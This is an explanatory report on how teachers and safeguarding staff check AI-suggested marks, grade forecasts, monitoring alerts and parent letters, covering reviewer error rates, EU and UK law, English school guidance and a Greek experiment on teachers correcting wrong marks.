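# Human verification of AI outputs that affect children in schools

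## What is checked, and what a check can achieve

Human verification, or review, of AI outputs in schools means that a person examines what an AI system has produced about a pupil and accepts, changes or rejects it. The reviewer may be a teacher, a member of the safeguarding staff, a school district official or an employee of the company that runs the software. Some of the systems are language models such as ChatGPT, which write text on request. Others are statistical programs that forecast results or scan what pupils type. Schools usually promise that somebody checks the output before it affects a child, but how well this protects the child depends largely on how likely the reviewer is to notice a mistake.

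The following examples are invented and take place on one November day at an English secondary school. An English teacher opens a set of Year 9 essays with marks suggested by a language model, including one mark of 11 out of 20. The head of sixth form looks at a tracking program's forecast that a girl applying to university will get a C in A-level chemistry. The designated safeguarding lead, the senior member of staff responsible for child protection, gets an automated alert because a boy has used a school laptop to type a sentence about wanting to die. A form tutor reads through a chatbot's draft of a letter telling parents that their son has missed nine days of school.

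### What the reviewer has to go on

The English teacher has the easiest job, at least in principle, because she can read the essay and check the mark of 11 against the mark scheme. If the essay deserved 15 and nobody notices, the error can have further consequences for the pupil. The Department for Education's *School and college voice* (2026) surveyed leaders of secondary schools in England about formal assessments of reading, writing and maths at ages 11 to 14, whoever marks them. Among leaders whose schools run these assessments, 88% said the school reports the results to parents and 87% said the results help to decide sets or streams, the groups into which schools sort pupils by attainment. A few wrong marks could put a child in the wrong group for a year. Language models also give different answers to the same question by design, so their feedback on equally good essays may be inconsistent,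 according to the Department for Education's *The safe and effective use of AI in education* (2026), a training course for school staff.

A head of sixth form who checks a program's forecast of a girl's chemistry grade in November cannot compare it with the result, which will not exist until August. She can only ask whether the program had the right test scores, and whether she knows something it had no data on, such as a term lost to illness. A forecast that is too low can lose the girl a university offer or put her off applying, and one that is too high can leave her holding offers whose conditions she will not meet. For younger pupils, a low forecast can directly limit the grade. In GCSE maths, a school that expects little of a boy may enter him for the Foundation tier, where the highest grade is a 5. Even the final result is an imperfect test of a forecast, since a pupil with a poor forecast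 may get extra teaching because of it and then do better than predicted. The Department for Education tells staff not to use AI to predict attainment at all.

The safeguarding alert is hard to judge without context. The boy did type the words, but the safeguarding lead needs to know whether he was writing about *Romeo and Juliet*, quoting a song or describing himself, and the alert alone may not show which. Peter Reeves, who heads digital education at the Cavendish Education Group, gives another example in a different module of the Department for Education course. Pupils reported that they had been speaking to adults on their phones. This raised safeguarding concerns, but the "adults" turned out to be WhatsApp's AI.

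A false positive, or a flag with no real concern behind it, can get a child pulled out of class and questioned. Where real concerns are rare, most flags may be false even if the software is fairly accurate. When the software fails to flag a real concern, which is a false negative, a child can be left in danger. Reading alerts more carefully won't catch these cases, because they produce no alert to review.

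The letter is probably the easiest of the four to approve without checking, because it reads well whether or not it is true. The tutor can find out whether the boy missed nine days or two only by looking at the attendance register. A wrong number can start a row at home about truancy that never happened, or leave parents thinking nothing is wrong, and the school may keep a copy of the letter on the boy's file.

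Checking a letter means tracing each claim back to a record, which is quick when the record is next to the output. Chris Loveday, vice principal of Barton Peveril sixth-form college, describes one example in the Department for Education course. New students upload a photo of their GCSE results slip, software enters the results into the college's system, and a member of staff compares the slip with the screen, which requires no judgement. He estimates that this saved about 600 hours of labour over two years of enrolment. A letter about a pupil's behaviour is slower to check when the facts behind it are spread across records, as they may be in two databases and one teacher's memory.

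### How many teachers use AI for letters and marks

Many teachers already use AI to write to parents. When the Department for Education surveyed teachers in England in December 2025, 82% in primary schools and 78% in secondary schools had used generative AI in their job. Of those users, 43% in primary and 38% in secondary had used it to communicate with parents, or roughly a third of all teachers. Other polls found similar rates. YouGov surveyed 1,033 UK teachers in June 2026 for the education technology show Bett. Of those who used AI, 39% drafted letters and emails to parents with it and 39% used it for pupil reports, according to Kenney in *AI use 'cuts teacher workload but not hours worked', study suggests*. Teacher Tapp, an app that polls thousands of teachers every day, found 41% for letters and 39% for reports, according to Wespieser in *From novelty to normal*.

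It is less clear how many teachers use AI for marking, because estimates depend on how the question is asked. The National Education Union's *State of education*, a survey of members in February 2026, found that 7% of teachers in English state schools used AI for marking. The figure for secondary teachers was 10%, up from 6% a year earlier. In the Bett poll, as Kenney reported, 8% of AI users marked or graded with it, or about 6% of all teachers. The Department for Education's figure is 34% of secondary AI users, but its category combines marking with assessments, plagiarism checks and feedback, so a teacher who only wrote a test might count. Wespieser gives 46% for marking, which seems inconsistent with her own conclusion that most use is not in marking. The low figures look more believable for marking in the strict sense, since two separate surveys that asked about it on its own produced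 almost the same result.

AI use among American teachers also rose quickly, from 32% in 2024 to 61% in 2025, according to EdWeek Research Center data reported in Langreo's *More Teachers Are Using AI in Their Classrooms. Here's Why* (2026). In the one US district studied in the American Institutes for Research's *Teaching With AI* (2026), parent communication was among the more common uses of AI and grading among the less common. The gap is narrower across 22 EU countries, where 26% of AI-using teachers use it to assess or mark work and 31% to write feedback or messages to parents (Euronews, 2025).

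None of this shows how closely those teachers read a draft before they send it. Close reading takes time, which most of them hoped to save. Wespieser notes that 35% of teachers in England who do not use AI told Teacher Tapp it would save no time because the outputs need checking. Joann Purcell, a maths teacher near Chicago, has given up on AI-written maths questions for that reason. She says in Michigan Public's *Most K-12 teachers say AI's impact on education will eclipse the internet* (2026) that if she has to hunt for the mistakes, she might as well write the question herself.

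### Before, afterwards, or when somebody complains

All four staff members in the invented Tuesday example check the output before it takes effect. Only a check made at this point can prevent the harm altogether, and it has to be repeated for every essay and letter.

A school can instead release the outputs and check a sample later, as when a head of department re-marks twenty essays at the end of term. This comes too late to change anything for most pupils, but it lets the school estimate how often the AI is wrong and, if the sample is large enough, find patterns that no single essay would reveal. In *Is It Ethical to Use AI to Grade?*, Schwartz (2025) describes a study in which Matt Johnson and Mo Zhang of the testing organisation ETS gave ChatGPT more than 13,000 student essays that expert raters had already scored. On a scale of 1 to 6, ChatGPT's scores averaged 0.9 points below the experts'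 for white, Black and Hispanic students and 1.1 below for Asian American students. A teacher checking one class set could not have detected that 0.2-point difference between groups. Models have changed a good deal since, so the sizes of these gaps may not hold now.

Complaints prompt the remaining checks. Children in the UK have a legal right to have inaccurate personal data corrected, as the Department for Education reminds staff, and parents can contact the school about a mark. Complaints reveal only the errors that somebody notices and minds. A pupil who got 15 for an essay worth 11 is unlikely to complain, and parents cannot dispute a flag they never heard about. A school that judges its AI by the number of complaints will therefore overestimate its accuracy, and will hear far more about harsh errors than generous ones.

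### How reviewers go wrong

The detection rate is the share of wrong AI outputs that reviewers correct. A false override occurs when a reviewer changes a correct output to a wrong one. Most discussion of "a human in the loop" is about detection and tends to leave out false overrides.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or to miss what it missed, when other available evidence shows it is wrong. A tutor who lets "nine days" stand with the register open in front of her is showing automation bias. If the register was offline that afternoon, she had nothing to check against, and a warning to be more vigilant would not have helped. In the Department for Education course, Merve Lapus of the charity Common Sense Media says the habit might form because the tool does well often enough that people get comfortable and stop scrutinising it. This is plausible, but it is a practitioner's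 concern rather than a measured finding.

Some people instead show algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's output more readily than the same output from a person. A teacher who is strongly averse will catch many incorrect marks but will also replace some correct ones with wrong ones.

Anchoring means being pulled towards a figure one has already seen, whoever supplied it. A colleague's pencilled 11 would influence the teacher as much as a computer's, so telling her that the mark came from a person would not remove the pull. Hiding the figure until she has settled on her own mark would prevent it. Schwartz describes an English teacher in San Diego, Jen Roberts, who works roughly like this. She reads a short paragraph and scores it herself, often from 1 to 4, and only then asks an AI tool for a score and comments. If she had decided on a 4, she pastes in the tool's praise, and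 for a 2 or 3 she uses its criticism. By her own account, this cuts her grading time by as much as 70 to 80% on some assignments, because writing the comments was the slow part. Most teachers who use AI to mark probably see its figure first, and a Greek grading experiment examined what they do when that figure is wrong.

Anchoring is not all loss, either. When the AI's mark is right, the pull towards it keeps a reviewer from spoiling it.

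### Errors left after review

Call the AI's error rate *e*, the detection rate *d* and the false override rate *o*, which is the share of correct outputs that reviewers change to wrong ones. Wrong outputs that slip through make up *e*(1 − *d*) of the total, and correct outputs that reviewers spoil make up (1 − *e*)*o*. The share still wrong after review is the sum:

*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*o*

In an example with invented numbers, an AI system suggests 10,000 marks, of which 500 are wrong. Reviewers fix 60% of the wrong marks, which leaves 200, but they also make 2% of the 9,500 correct marks wrong, which adds 190. After review, 390 marks are wrong, 22% fewer than before. A school that knew only the detection rate might tell parents, truthfully, that its teachers catch 60% of the errors, although review reduced the number of wrong marks by much less.

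Review helps only if the errors left are fewer than the errors at the start:

*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*o* < *e*

Subtracting *e*(1 − *d*) from both sides leaves (1 − *e*)*o* < *ed*, which means that reviewers must fix more marks than they spoil. At a 5% error rate there are 19 correct marks for every wrong one, so a reviewer has to be more than 19 times as likely to change a wrong mark as a correct one. The invented reviewers meet this condition because they change 60% of wrong marks and 2% of correct ones, which makes them 30 times as likely to change a wrong mark. With a false override rate of 3.2%, they would have spoiled slightly more marks than they fixed.

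The condition gets harder to meet as the AI improves. These are the same reviewers, still catching 60% and spoiling 2%, with AI systems of different quality:

| AI error rate | Wrong before review | Wrong marks missed | Correct marks spoiled | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 800 | 160 | 960 |
| 5% | 500 | 200 | 190 | 390 |
| 2% | 200 | 80 | 196 | 276 |

In the bottom row, the pupils would have been better off if nobody had changed the marks. These reviewers break even at an error rate of about 3.2%. Real reviewers' *d* and *o* would change from row to row, since people who rarely see an error may stop looking for one, or may learn to leave marks alone. Still, a check that did more good than harm with one version of a product may not do so with the next, and a school that never measured *d* and *o* could not tell.

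By the same arithmetic, checking a sample corrects few errors. At the 5% error rate, these reviewers remove an average of 0.011 errors for each mark they examine, so checking a random 200 of the 10,000 marks would remove about two errors.

The formula counts every output as either right or wrong, so a school has to decide first whether a score that is one mark out is an error or ordinary disagreement between markers. It also assumes that a reviewer who changes a wrong mark changes it to the right one. Nobody can work out *e* for forecasts until the results arrive, and for flags the formula covers only the alerts that the software raised.

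It also counts all errors equally, which is plainly wrong for safeguarding. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 90 of 100 flags are false. The safeguarding lead correctly dismisses 72 of the false flags and wrongly dismisses one of the ten real ones. Errors fall from 90 to 19, a far better result than the teachers achieved with their marks, but one of those 19 errors is a dismissed flag about a child in danger.

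## Who is assigned to check: law, official guidance and staff roles

The European and British rules on human oversight cover who the reviewer is, what they must understand, and whether they are free to disagree with the AI's output. They do not set a share of errors that the reviewer must catch. A school can therefore follow every rule while its staff miss most errors, although a reviewer with no training, evidence or authority will probably miss more.

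### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. In education, these are systems that decide admissions or assign pupils to schools and courses, evaluate learning outcomes, assess what level of education a person should get, or watch for cheating during tests. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a consultation text from May, give examples of systems that are and are not high-risk. A program that proposes marks for tests counting towards a final grade is high-risk, and so is one that recommends a special education placement. Software that only gives feedback on practice work is not high-risk. A system that watches corridors for bullying is also not high-risk, unless it identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data.

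In the EU, the suggested mark of 11 from the previous section's invented school would be high-risk if it counted towards an end-of-year grade. The chemistry forecast would probably be high-risk if the school used it to decide which course the girl could take, but perhaps not if it only told her teachers that she needed help. The letter about absences and the alert about the boy would probably both fall outside the list. The Act's oversight duties would therefore probably not cover the alert, although it is the only one of the four outputs where a missed error could lead to a death.

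The Commission's distinction between grades and feedback is open to challenge, and its guidelines do not bind the courts. The Act covers the evaluation of learning outcomes "including when those outcomes are used to steer the learning process" (quoted in slides by Limante, 2026). A maths program that picks a pupil's next exercises from her last answers seems to do this, yet the Commission treats such programs as low-risk learning support.

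A supplier cannot get a product off the list by promising that a teacher will check it. According to the European Commission, human involvement does not by itself affect the classification, because it does not change what the system is for. Suppliers can claim an exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks, such as averaging marks that teachers have already given, but not if the system profiles pupils by automatically processing their personal data to evaluate or predict something about them.

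Article 14 of the Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act names. A warning on the screen might satisfy this last requirement even if it makes no one more careful.

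Article 26 requires the organisation using the system, here the school, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. One person may not have all of these. A newly qualified teacher may judge essays well but hesitate to contradict software that the head teacher chose. The untrained principal at Kenwood High School in Maryland had authority over her school's response to a gun alert but did not know the system.

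Schools do not have to comply with these duties yet. According to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, a summary for education technology companies, a 2026 amending law called the Omnibus moved the start date for high-risk systems in education to 2 December 2027. The Omnibus also softened the Act's separate duty on AI literacy, which was the closest thing to a training requirement before that date.

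### When human involvement counts as meaningful

Data protection law covers a wider range of outputs because it applies to any significant decision about a person. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent. A school's decision about a pupil falls outside Article 22 if a person, rather than the program, really makes it.

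The UK kept the same rule after leaving the EU but has now loosened it. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, and the change took effect on 5 February 2026 (Leiu, *Automated decision-making*, 2026). The lawyer Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the old rule was a general ban with narrow exceptions, while the new one is more permissive and relies on safeguards. An organisation may now leave many significant decisions entirely to software if it informs the people affected and lets them make representations, contest the decision and get a human to intervene.

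The rules stay stricter for sensitive information, including information about health. If the monitoring software read the boy's sentence about wanting to die and sent his name to the police without anyone at the school looking at it, that would probably be a significant decision based partly on health data. The school would need either his explicit consent or a substantial public interest. In the second case, the decision would also have to be required or authorised by law, or necessary for a contract. Having the safeguarding lead look first is much safer, both legally and for the boy.

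What counts as a real human decision is up to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, at least until a court or minister intervenes. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making, is a draft that sets out what "meaningful human involvement" would take:

- The reviewer assesses the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome.
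- The reviewer is able to influence the outcome.
- The reviewer has the discretion and authority to alter the decision.
- The reviewer has the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks.
- The reviewer takes into account the data and factors behind the decision.

Reviewers should apply these criteria to every decision before it takes effect, and the organisation should record what they did. Spot checks are not enough, because decisions that nobody reviews remain fully automated. A head of department who re-marks twenty essays in July may learn a lot about the AI, but the other pupils' marks are still fully automated.

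The ICO gives an example similar to the form tutor's letter. An automated clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a human resources manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning. The ICO accepts this as meaningful involvement. By the same reasoning, the tutor's approval would count if she looked at the attendance register, but probably not if she only corrected the spelling.

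The English teacher meets most of the criteria easily, since she can read the essay and change the mark, though she might struggle to explain the logic of a language model. The head of sixth form has more trouble with the chemistry forecast because it is a profile, and the ICO warns that reviewers often find profiling hard to explain or challenge. The ICO asks for particular care where children are involved, and lists awarding grades as something that may have a significant effect. A single mark on a Year 9 essay probably doesn't have such an effect, but a mark that puts a pupil in a lower set for a year might.

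These criteria are provisional. The ICO's consultation page, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), says the guidance will feed into a statutory code of practice on AI. The law firm Edwin Coe, in *AI and recruitment*, expected the final guidance later in 2026. Ministers can also make regulations that declare particular kinds of review meaningful or not. Some clarity is needed, since the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations apply the idea of meaningful review inconsistently.

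It is hard to tell a real review from a token one. In 2019 the ICO suggested that organisations look for reviewers who routinely agreed with an AI system and could not show that they had genuinely assessed its output, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). Decisions reviewed this way might count as solely automated. The ICO also thought reviewers should feel confident that they would not be penalised for overriding the system.

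The second half of that test matters more than the first, because agreement rates are a poor guide to how well staff check. The hypothetical reviewers in the previous section fixed 60% of wrong marks and wrongly changed 2% of correct ones, when 5% of the AI's marks were wrong. They therefore changed 3% of all marks correctly and 1.9% incorrectly, and agreed with the AI 95.1% of the time. A perfect reviewer would agree 95% of the time, so a school that looked only at how often staff changed a mark could not tell the two apart.

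The safeguards in the new UK rules, including the right to contest a decision, apply only to solely automated decisions. Once a school can say that a person was meaningfully involved, the pupil loses those safeguards, though she keeps other rights, such as the right to have inaccurate data corrected. A weak review that is mistaken for meaningful involvement could therefore leave her worse off than no review. The AI Act avoids this problem because a high-risk system stays high-risk however many people check it.

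### What English schools must do

In its policy paper *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) in education*, the Department for Education tells staff to use professional judgement to check what AI produces, and holds the person who produces a document and their organisation responsible for its final content. Nobody in an English school has the job title of AI reviewer, so a tutor who uses AI to write a letter about absences is also its reviewer. Schools may ask a colleague to read the letter too, but the tutor and the school are responsible for it whether or not they do.

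The department recommends that all school staff follow its *Safe use of generative AI in education module 3* (2025), a training module it updated on 19 May 2026. The module covers the risks of generative AI and what staff must do to use it safely. The department also tells staff to follow its policy paper and product safety standards. The module gives the tutor and the English teacher some general training, but it does not teach them about the mistakes a particular marking product tends to make, which would be closer to what the ICO has in mind.

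The product standards in the Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2025) are mainly for the companies that develop and supply AI products to schools. In the first edition, the department wanted products to alert "local supervisors" when a pupil looked for harmful content or seemed to disclose a safeguarding concern. That phrase could mean a class teacher or the safeguarding lead, so a school still has to decide who receives the alerts. On 19 January 2026, the department added standards on mental health, manipulation, and pupils' cognitive, emotional and social development.

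Safeguarding is the exception to this loose allocation. Schools must follow the Department for Education's *Keeping children safe in education* (2015), and all staff must read part one. The department revises the guidance regularly, and the 2026 edition came into force on 1 September. The designated safeguarding lead's remit includes online safety and an understanding of the school's filtering and monitoring systems. The lead or a deputy should be available to staff during school hours in term time, but this requirement does not cover alerts that arrive at night.

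The 2026 edition also made an annual review of filtering and monitoring a requirement, according to SWGfL's *Keeping Children Safe in Education 2026* (2026). SWGfL, an online safety charity, says in *Online Safety Policy Templates Updated* that the review is a job for senior leaders or the safeguarding lead, working with the IT provider, and must be recorded. The review checks the system and is separate from the lead's decisions about individual pupils. It could show that the software has stopped sending alerts.

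The guidance mentions parents mainly as people to inform. The paragraphs reproduced in Eduverse's *KCSIE 2026* say parents are likely to find it helpful to know what systems a school uses to filter and monitor what children do online. That information would not tell them who dismissed or acted on an alert about their own child.

### Marks that count towards a qualification

The rules are strictest for qualifications such as GCSEs and A-levels. Ofqual, the regulator of qualifications in England, told exam boards and other awarding organisations in September 2023 that they could not use AI as the sole marker of students' work. Ofqual (2024) explained that its rules require human judgement in marking decisions, and that bias, errors or a lack of transparency could make results unfair. The ban does not cover a computer that applies a fixed marking scheme set by experts, which Ofqual does not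 regard as AI.

Ofqual kept the same position in a January 2026 blog post, *Using AI in marking*. It thinks AI is "nowhere near ready" to take over high-stakes marking but sees promise in using it to train examiners and check the quality of their marking. Ofqual's accompanying working paper, *Principles of AI use in marking*, argues that policy should take account of ethical and social concerns as well as accuracy. Ofqual replaced its 2024 policy paper on 16 July 2026, but its regulatory approach "remains the same", according to a notice carried in BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*.

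A ban on AI as the sole marker leaves open how much the human must do. Ofqual defines an assessor as a person who marks or reviews marking by using criteria to judge a learner's attainment, according to Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work*. Gateway, an awarding organisation, applies this to work that schools and colleges mark themselves. A person who only clicked "approve" on 150 suggested marks would hardly be using criteria to judge attainment.

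The Joint Council for Qualifications (JCQ), which represents the largest exam boards, removes most of the doubt about who must check when schools mark coursework and other assessments. Under JCQ's *AI Use in Assessments* (2025), schools that have considered data privacy may let teachers use AI to help with marking. A human assessor must still review all of the work, decide what mark it deserves regardless of the AI tool's output, and remain responsible for that mark. This rule doesn't cover the Year 9 essay in the invented school because the essay doesn't count towards a qualification.

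### Rules in the United States

No US federal law gives schools an equivalent of Article 14 or the ICO's criteria, but older federal regulations reserve some decisions for people, regardless of what software produced the evidence. A group of qualified professionals and, unusually, the child's parent must decide whether a child is eligible for special education, and they may not use any single measure as the sole criterion. A risk score could inform their decision but not replace it.

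Under the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act, parents can also ask a school to correct a record that is inaccurate or misleading. If the school refuses, they are entitled to a hearing run by someone with no direct interest in the outcome. Parents could use this process to correct a letter that gave the wrong number of absences, but not to dispute a grade just because they thought an essay deserved a better one.

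State rules vary in how precisely they identify the reviewer. Washington's education department published guidance in 2024 that describes good practice as human inquiry, then AI, then human reflection, but doesn't specify who should carry out the human steps. Nevada passed a law in 2025 that bars public schools from using AI to do the mental health work of school counsellors, psychologists and social workers. The law reserves this work for those professions rather than having them supervise AI that does it.

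When Texas introduced computer scoring of written answers in its state tests, people were to rescore about a quarter of them, the Texas Tribune reported in April 2024. The reviewers were scorers hired for the purpose, not the children's own teachers. Under the ICO's draft criteria, the answers that no person scored would have had no meaningful human involvement, although families could request a rescore.

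### How the work is divided, and the time it takes

The table shows how English schools usually assign these checks. Individual schools differ, and the evidence column assumes that the reviewer can access the relevant records.

| Output | Who checks | What they see | Time they have | May they overrule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested mark for classwork | Class teacher | The pupil's work, the mark scheme and the suggested mark | Whatever the timetable leaves | Yes |
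| Mark for coursework towards a qualification | Teacher acting as assessor | All the work and the marking criteria | No set minutes, but enough to review all the work | Yes, and the assessor must decide the mark |
| Predicted grade for a university application | Subject teacher or head of sixth form | Past results and what staff know about the pupil | Until the application goes in | Yes, and official advice is not to use AI for this |
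| Safeguarding flag | Safeguarding lead or deputy, sometimes after a company's own reviewer | The alert, plus school records if they look them up | No set minutes, but immediate danger needs immediate action | Yes, they can dismiss it or act on it |
| Letter to parents | The member of staff who sends it | The draft, plus the register or behaviour log if they open it | Whatever the timetable leaves | Yes |

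The right-hand column shows that school staff may overrule the AI in every row, but none of the English rules described here sets a minimum time for checking each output. A reviewer who has full authority but no time will tend to use that authority very little.

If a teacher with five classes of 30 spends three minutes on each of 150 essays with AI-suggested marks, she needs seven and a half hours. Marking them from scratch at ten minutes each would take 25 hours, so the AI appears to save her 17 and a half hours.

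Three minutes per essay is tight. Adults typically read about 240 words a minute, so reading a 500-word essay once takes just over two minutes. That leaves her about 55 seconds to apply the mark scheme, compare her judgement with the suggested mark and record any change. In 90 seconds, she could not finish reading most of the essays.

Teachers in English state schools that follow the national pay and conditions document get at least 10% of their timetabled teaching time for planning, preparation and assessment. For someone who teaches 22 hours a week, the minimum is 2.2 hours, so checking one set of essays, even at seven and a half hours, would use up more than three weeks of this time and leave none for planning lessons. Many teachers would do the checking in the evening, when they are tired.

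She could instead use the same 450 minutes to mark 45 of the essays carefully, at ten minutes each, and leave the other 105 unchecked. If 5% of the suggested marks are wrong, or 7.5 out of 150 on average, and her careful marking is perfect, she would fix 2.25 errors. If she checked all 150 quickly and performed like the invented reviewers above, she would fix 4.5 errors but spoil 2.85 correct marks, a net gain of 1.65.

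With these numbers, carefully checking fewer essays does slightly more good overall than quickly checking them all. But it treats pupils unequally, and it would break JCQ's rule if the essays were coursework. Where a mark amounts to a significant decision, the marking of the 105 unchecked essays would count as solely automated under the ICO's draft criteria. The legal preference for checking everything is reasonable because every pupil deserves a human decision, but it pushes reviewers towards quick checks unless schools give them enough time.

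The conflict is clearer with coursework. A teacher reading at the same speed needs almost 17 minutes just to read a 4,000-word essay. A teacher who spends three minutes on it cannot have reviewed all of it, even if the school's records show a full review.

### The case against relying on a required reviewer

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, thinks such rules can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of algorithms that governments use. He starts from evidence that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require. They struggle to judge the quality of an algorithm's advice and often override it in the wrong cases.

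If he is right, the requirement makes things worse in a second way. A government can defend an otherwise indefensible algorithm by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. The public gets a false sense of security, and both the agency and the company that sold the product can blame the official when something goes wrong. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

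In a school, for example, a supplier might admit that its marking software sometimes misjudges essays but add that the teacher is always in control. The head teacher might repeat this to parents. If a pupil then ended up in the wrong set, the supplier could point to its terms of use, and the teacher would have to explain why she approved the mark after three minutes.

Green proposes shifting the burden of proof to agencies. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and show evidence that people can oversee it as proposed. The public would then review that justification and approve or reject it. Before buying the marking software, the school would have to test whether teachers catch its errors, which is more than the English rules described here require.

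The best argument for a named reviewer is about accountability more than accuracy. Parents cannot usefully question a language model, and Ofqual warns that explanations for AI marks may be unreliable or unavailable. But they can ask a teacher why she gave a mark of 11, show her what she missed, and appeal to her head of department if she refuses to change it. A named reviewer also has professional duties and a reputation to protect. Even if she catches few errors at first, the family knows whom to approach, and a successful complaint may lead the school to check other marks.

 

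That reply works only if the family knows that AI was involved and who checked it. From December 2027 at the earliest, the AI Act will require organisations to tell people when they use high-risk systems to make or help make decisions about them. The new UK duty to inform people about automated decisions does not apply if a person was meaningfully involved in the decision. The parents of the invented Year 9 pupil might therefore see a mark of 11 with the teacher's name on it and never learn that software suggested it.

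Green's criticism and the reply are largely compatible. A named teacher gives parents someone to complain to about an individual mark, which is useful even when the software is poor. But the teacher did not choose the software or decide to allow only three minutes per essay. Parents who object to those decisions need to know who made them, which in most schools means the head teacher and governors.

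## Whether teachers correct wrong AI marks

Requiring a teacher to approve a suggested mark protects the pupil only if the teacher changes the mark when it is wrong. The most direct evidence comes from *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), which reports a preregistered experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. The teachers saw a wrong mark, which some were told came from a colleague and others from an algorithm. On average, they left between about half and two-thirds of the error in place, whoever they thought had made it. When the mark was too low, they left slightly more of the error if they thought it came from an algorithm.

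### How the Greek experiment worked

The researchers recruited working teachers through school email lists, regional school boards and professional forums, and gave €0.50 to charity for each completed survey. The median teacher took 7.2 minutes. Each teacher saw one pupil's exercise from their own field, such as maths, science or Ancient Greek. It came with a list showing whether each of the pupil's five answers was correct, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong.

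In the harsh version, four answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the suggested 5 was three points too low. In the lenient version, only one answer was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the same 5 was three points too high. A computer randomly assigned each teacher one version and a label saying the mark came from either a human colleague or an algorithmic grading system. The teacher then entered the mark they thought the work deserved.

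Goulas and colleagues measured how far this mark was from the fair one:

gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|

A teacher who left the 5 alone had a gap of 3 in either version, and a teacher who entered the fair mark had a gap of 0. These were the averages:

| Suggested mark of 5 | Fair mark | Mean gap, "colleague" | Mean gap, "algorithm" | Raw difference | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
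|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.384 | 1.584 | +0.200 | +0.300 (0.104 to 0.496) |
| Too lenient | 2 | 1.930 | 1.813 | −0.117 | −0.108 (−0.627 to 0.412) |

In the main result, the gap for harsh marks was 22% larger under the algorithm label. The 22% is the adjusted difference, 0.300, divided by the colleague group's gap of 1.384. The raw difference between the two averages is only 0.200, or about 14%.

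The higher figure comes from a regression, a statistical model that adjusts for differences between the teachers in each group. The difference is 0.264 after adjusting only for subject and county, and 0.300 after also adjusting for characteristics such as age, education, experience and how generously the teacher had marked a practice exercise. The method is legitimate, but it is a little surprising that the adjustments increase the raw difference by half, because random assignment should already have made the groups similar. The confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, includes the raw figure. Both the raw and adjusted differences are small in practice, at a fifth to a third of a mark out of ten.

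### Most of the remaining error had nothing to do with AI

When teachers thought a colleague had given the harsh 5, their own marks still differed from the fair mark by an average of 46% of the original three-point error. When they thought an algorithm had given it, the figure was 53%. For lenient marks, the figures were 64% with the colleague label and 60% with the algorithm label. Most press coverage focused on the difference between the labels, although Silicon Canals noted that teachers missed the fair mark by a wide margin under both. On these results, a school that hid that its suggested marks came from software would remove only a small part of the problem.

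The averages do not give a detection rate, because different behaviour can produce similar averages. If every teacher in the harsh version either left the 5 alone or changed it to 8, the averages would mean that 54% corrected the colleague's mark and 47% corrected the algorithm's. But if every teacher had compromised on a mark of about 6.5, the averages would be much the same, and nobody would have fully corrected the mark.

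Goulas and colleagues report that teachers anchored strongly on the suggested mark. That is probably right, but no teachers in the experiment marked the exercise without a suggestion, so the results cannot show how much of the gap came from anchoring. Some teachers might have given the work with four correct answers a 7 anyway because they thought the one mistake was serious.

Teachers also left over-generous marks further from the fair mark than harsh ones. Under the colleague label, the average gap was 1.93 for lenient marks and 1.38 for harsh ones. Teachers may not have been worse at noticing generous errors, because, as Silicon Canals points out, a tendency to mark upwards will move a 5 towards a fair mark of 8 but keep it away from a fair mark of 2.

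Some of that generosity may have been deliberate. In a comment at the end of the survey, one teacher asked how to grade a child from Egypt who would be married off at 12 if held back a year. A teacher with that pupil in mind might read the list, decide that the exercise deserves a 2, and still enter a 4. The experiment would count this as an uncorrected error, even though she knew the mark was too high.

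### Whether the direction of the error matters

When the suggested mark was too lenient, the average gap was slightly smaller under the algorithm label, but the difference was not statistically significant and could easily have arisen by chance.

The paper's claim that teachers corrected lenient mistakes "equally well" is stronger than its data support. The confidence interval runs from −0.63 to 0.41, so the label could have had an effect as large as the one for harsh marks, in either direction. An analysis that combined both versions gives better evidence that the label's effect depends on whether the marks are too harsh or too lenient, because it found a statistically significant difference between the two.

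People who described the study often left out this condition. Monash University's press release, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, omitted the lenient result. One of the researchers also described the finding as though it applied to grading mistakes in general, in an op-ed for the Greek newspaper To Vima. The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* included the lenient result. Weighting the harsh and lenient versions equally gives average raw gaps of 1.70 under the algorithm label and 1.66 under the colleague label, so overall, teachers in this experiment hardly deferred more to AI than to a colleague.

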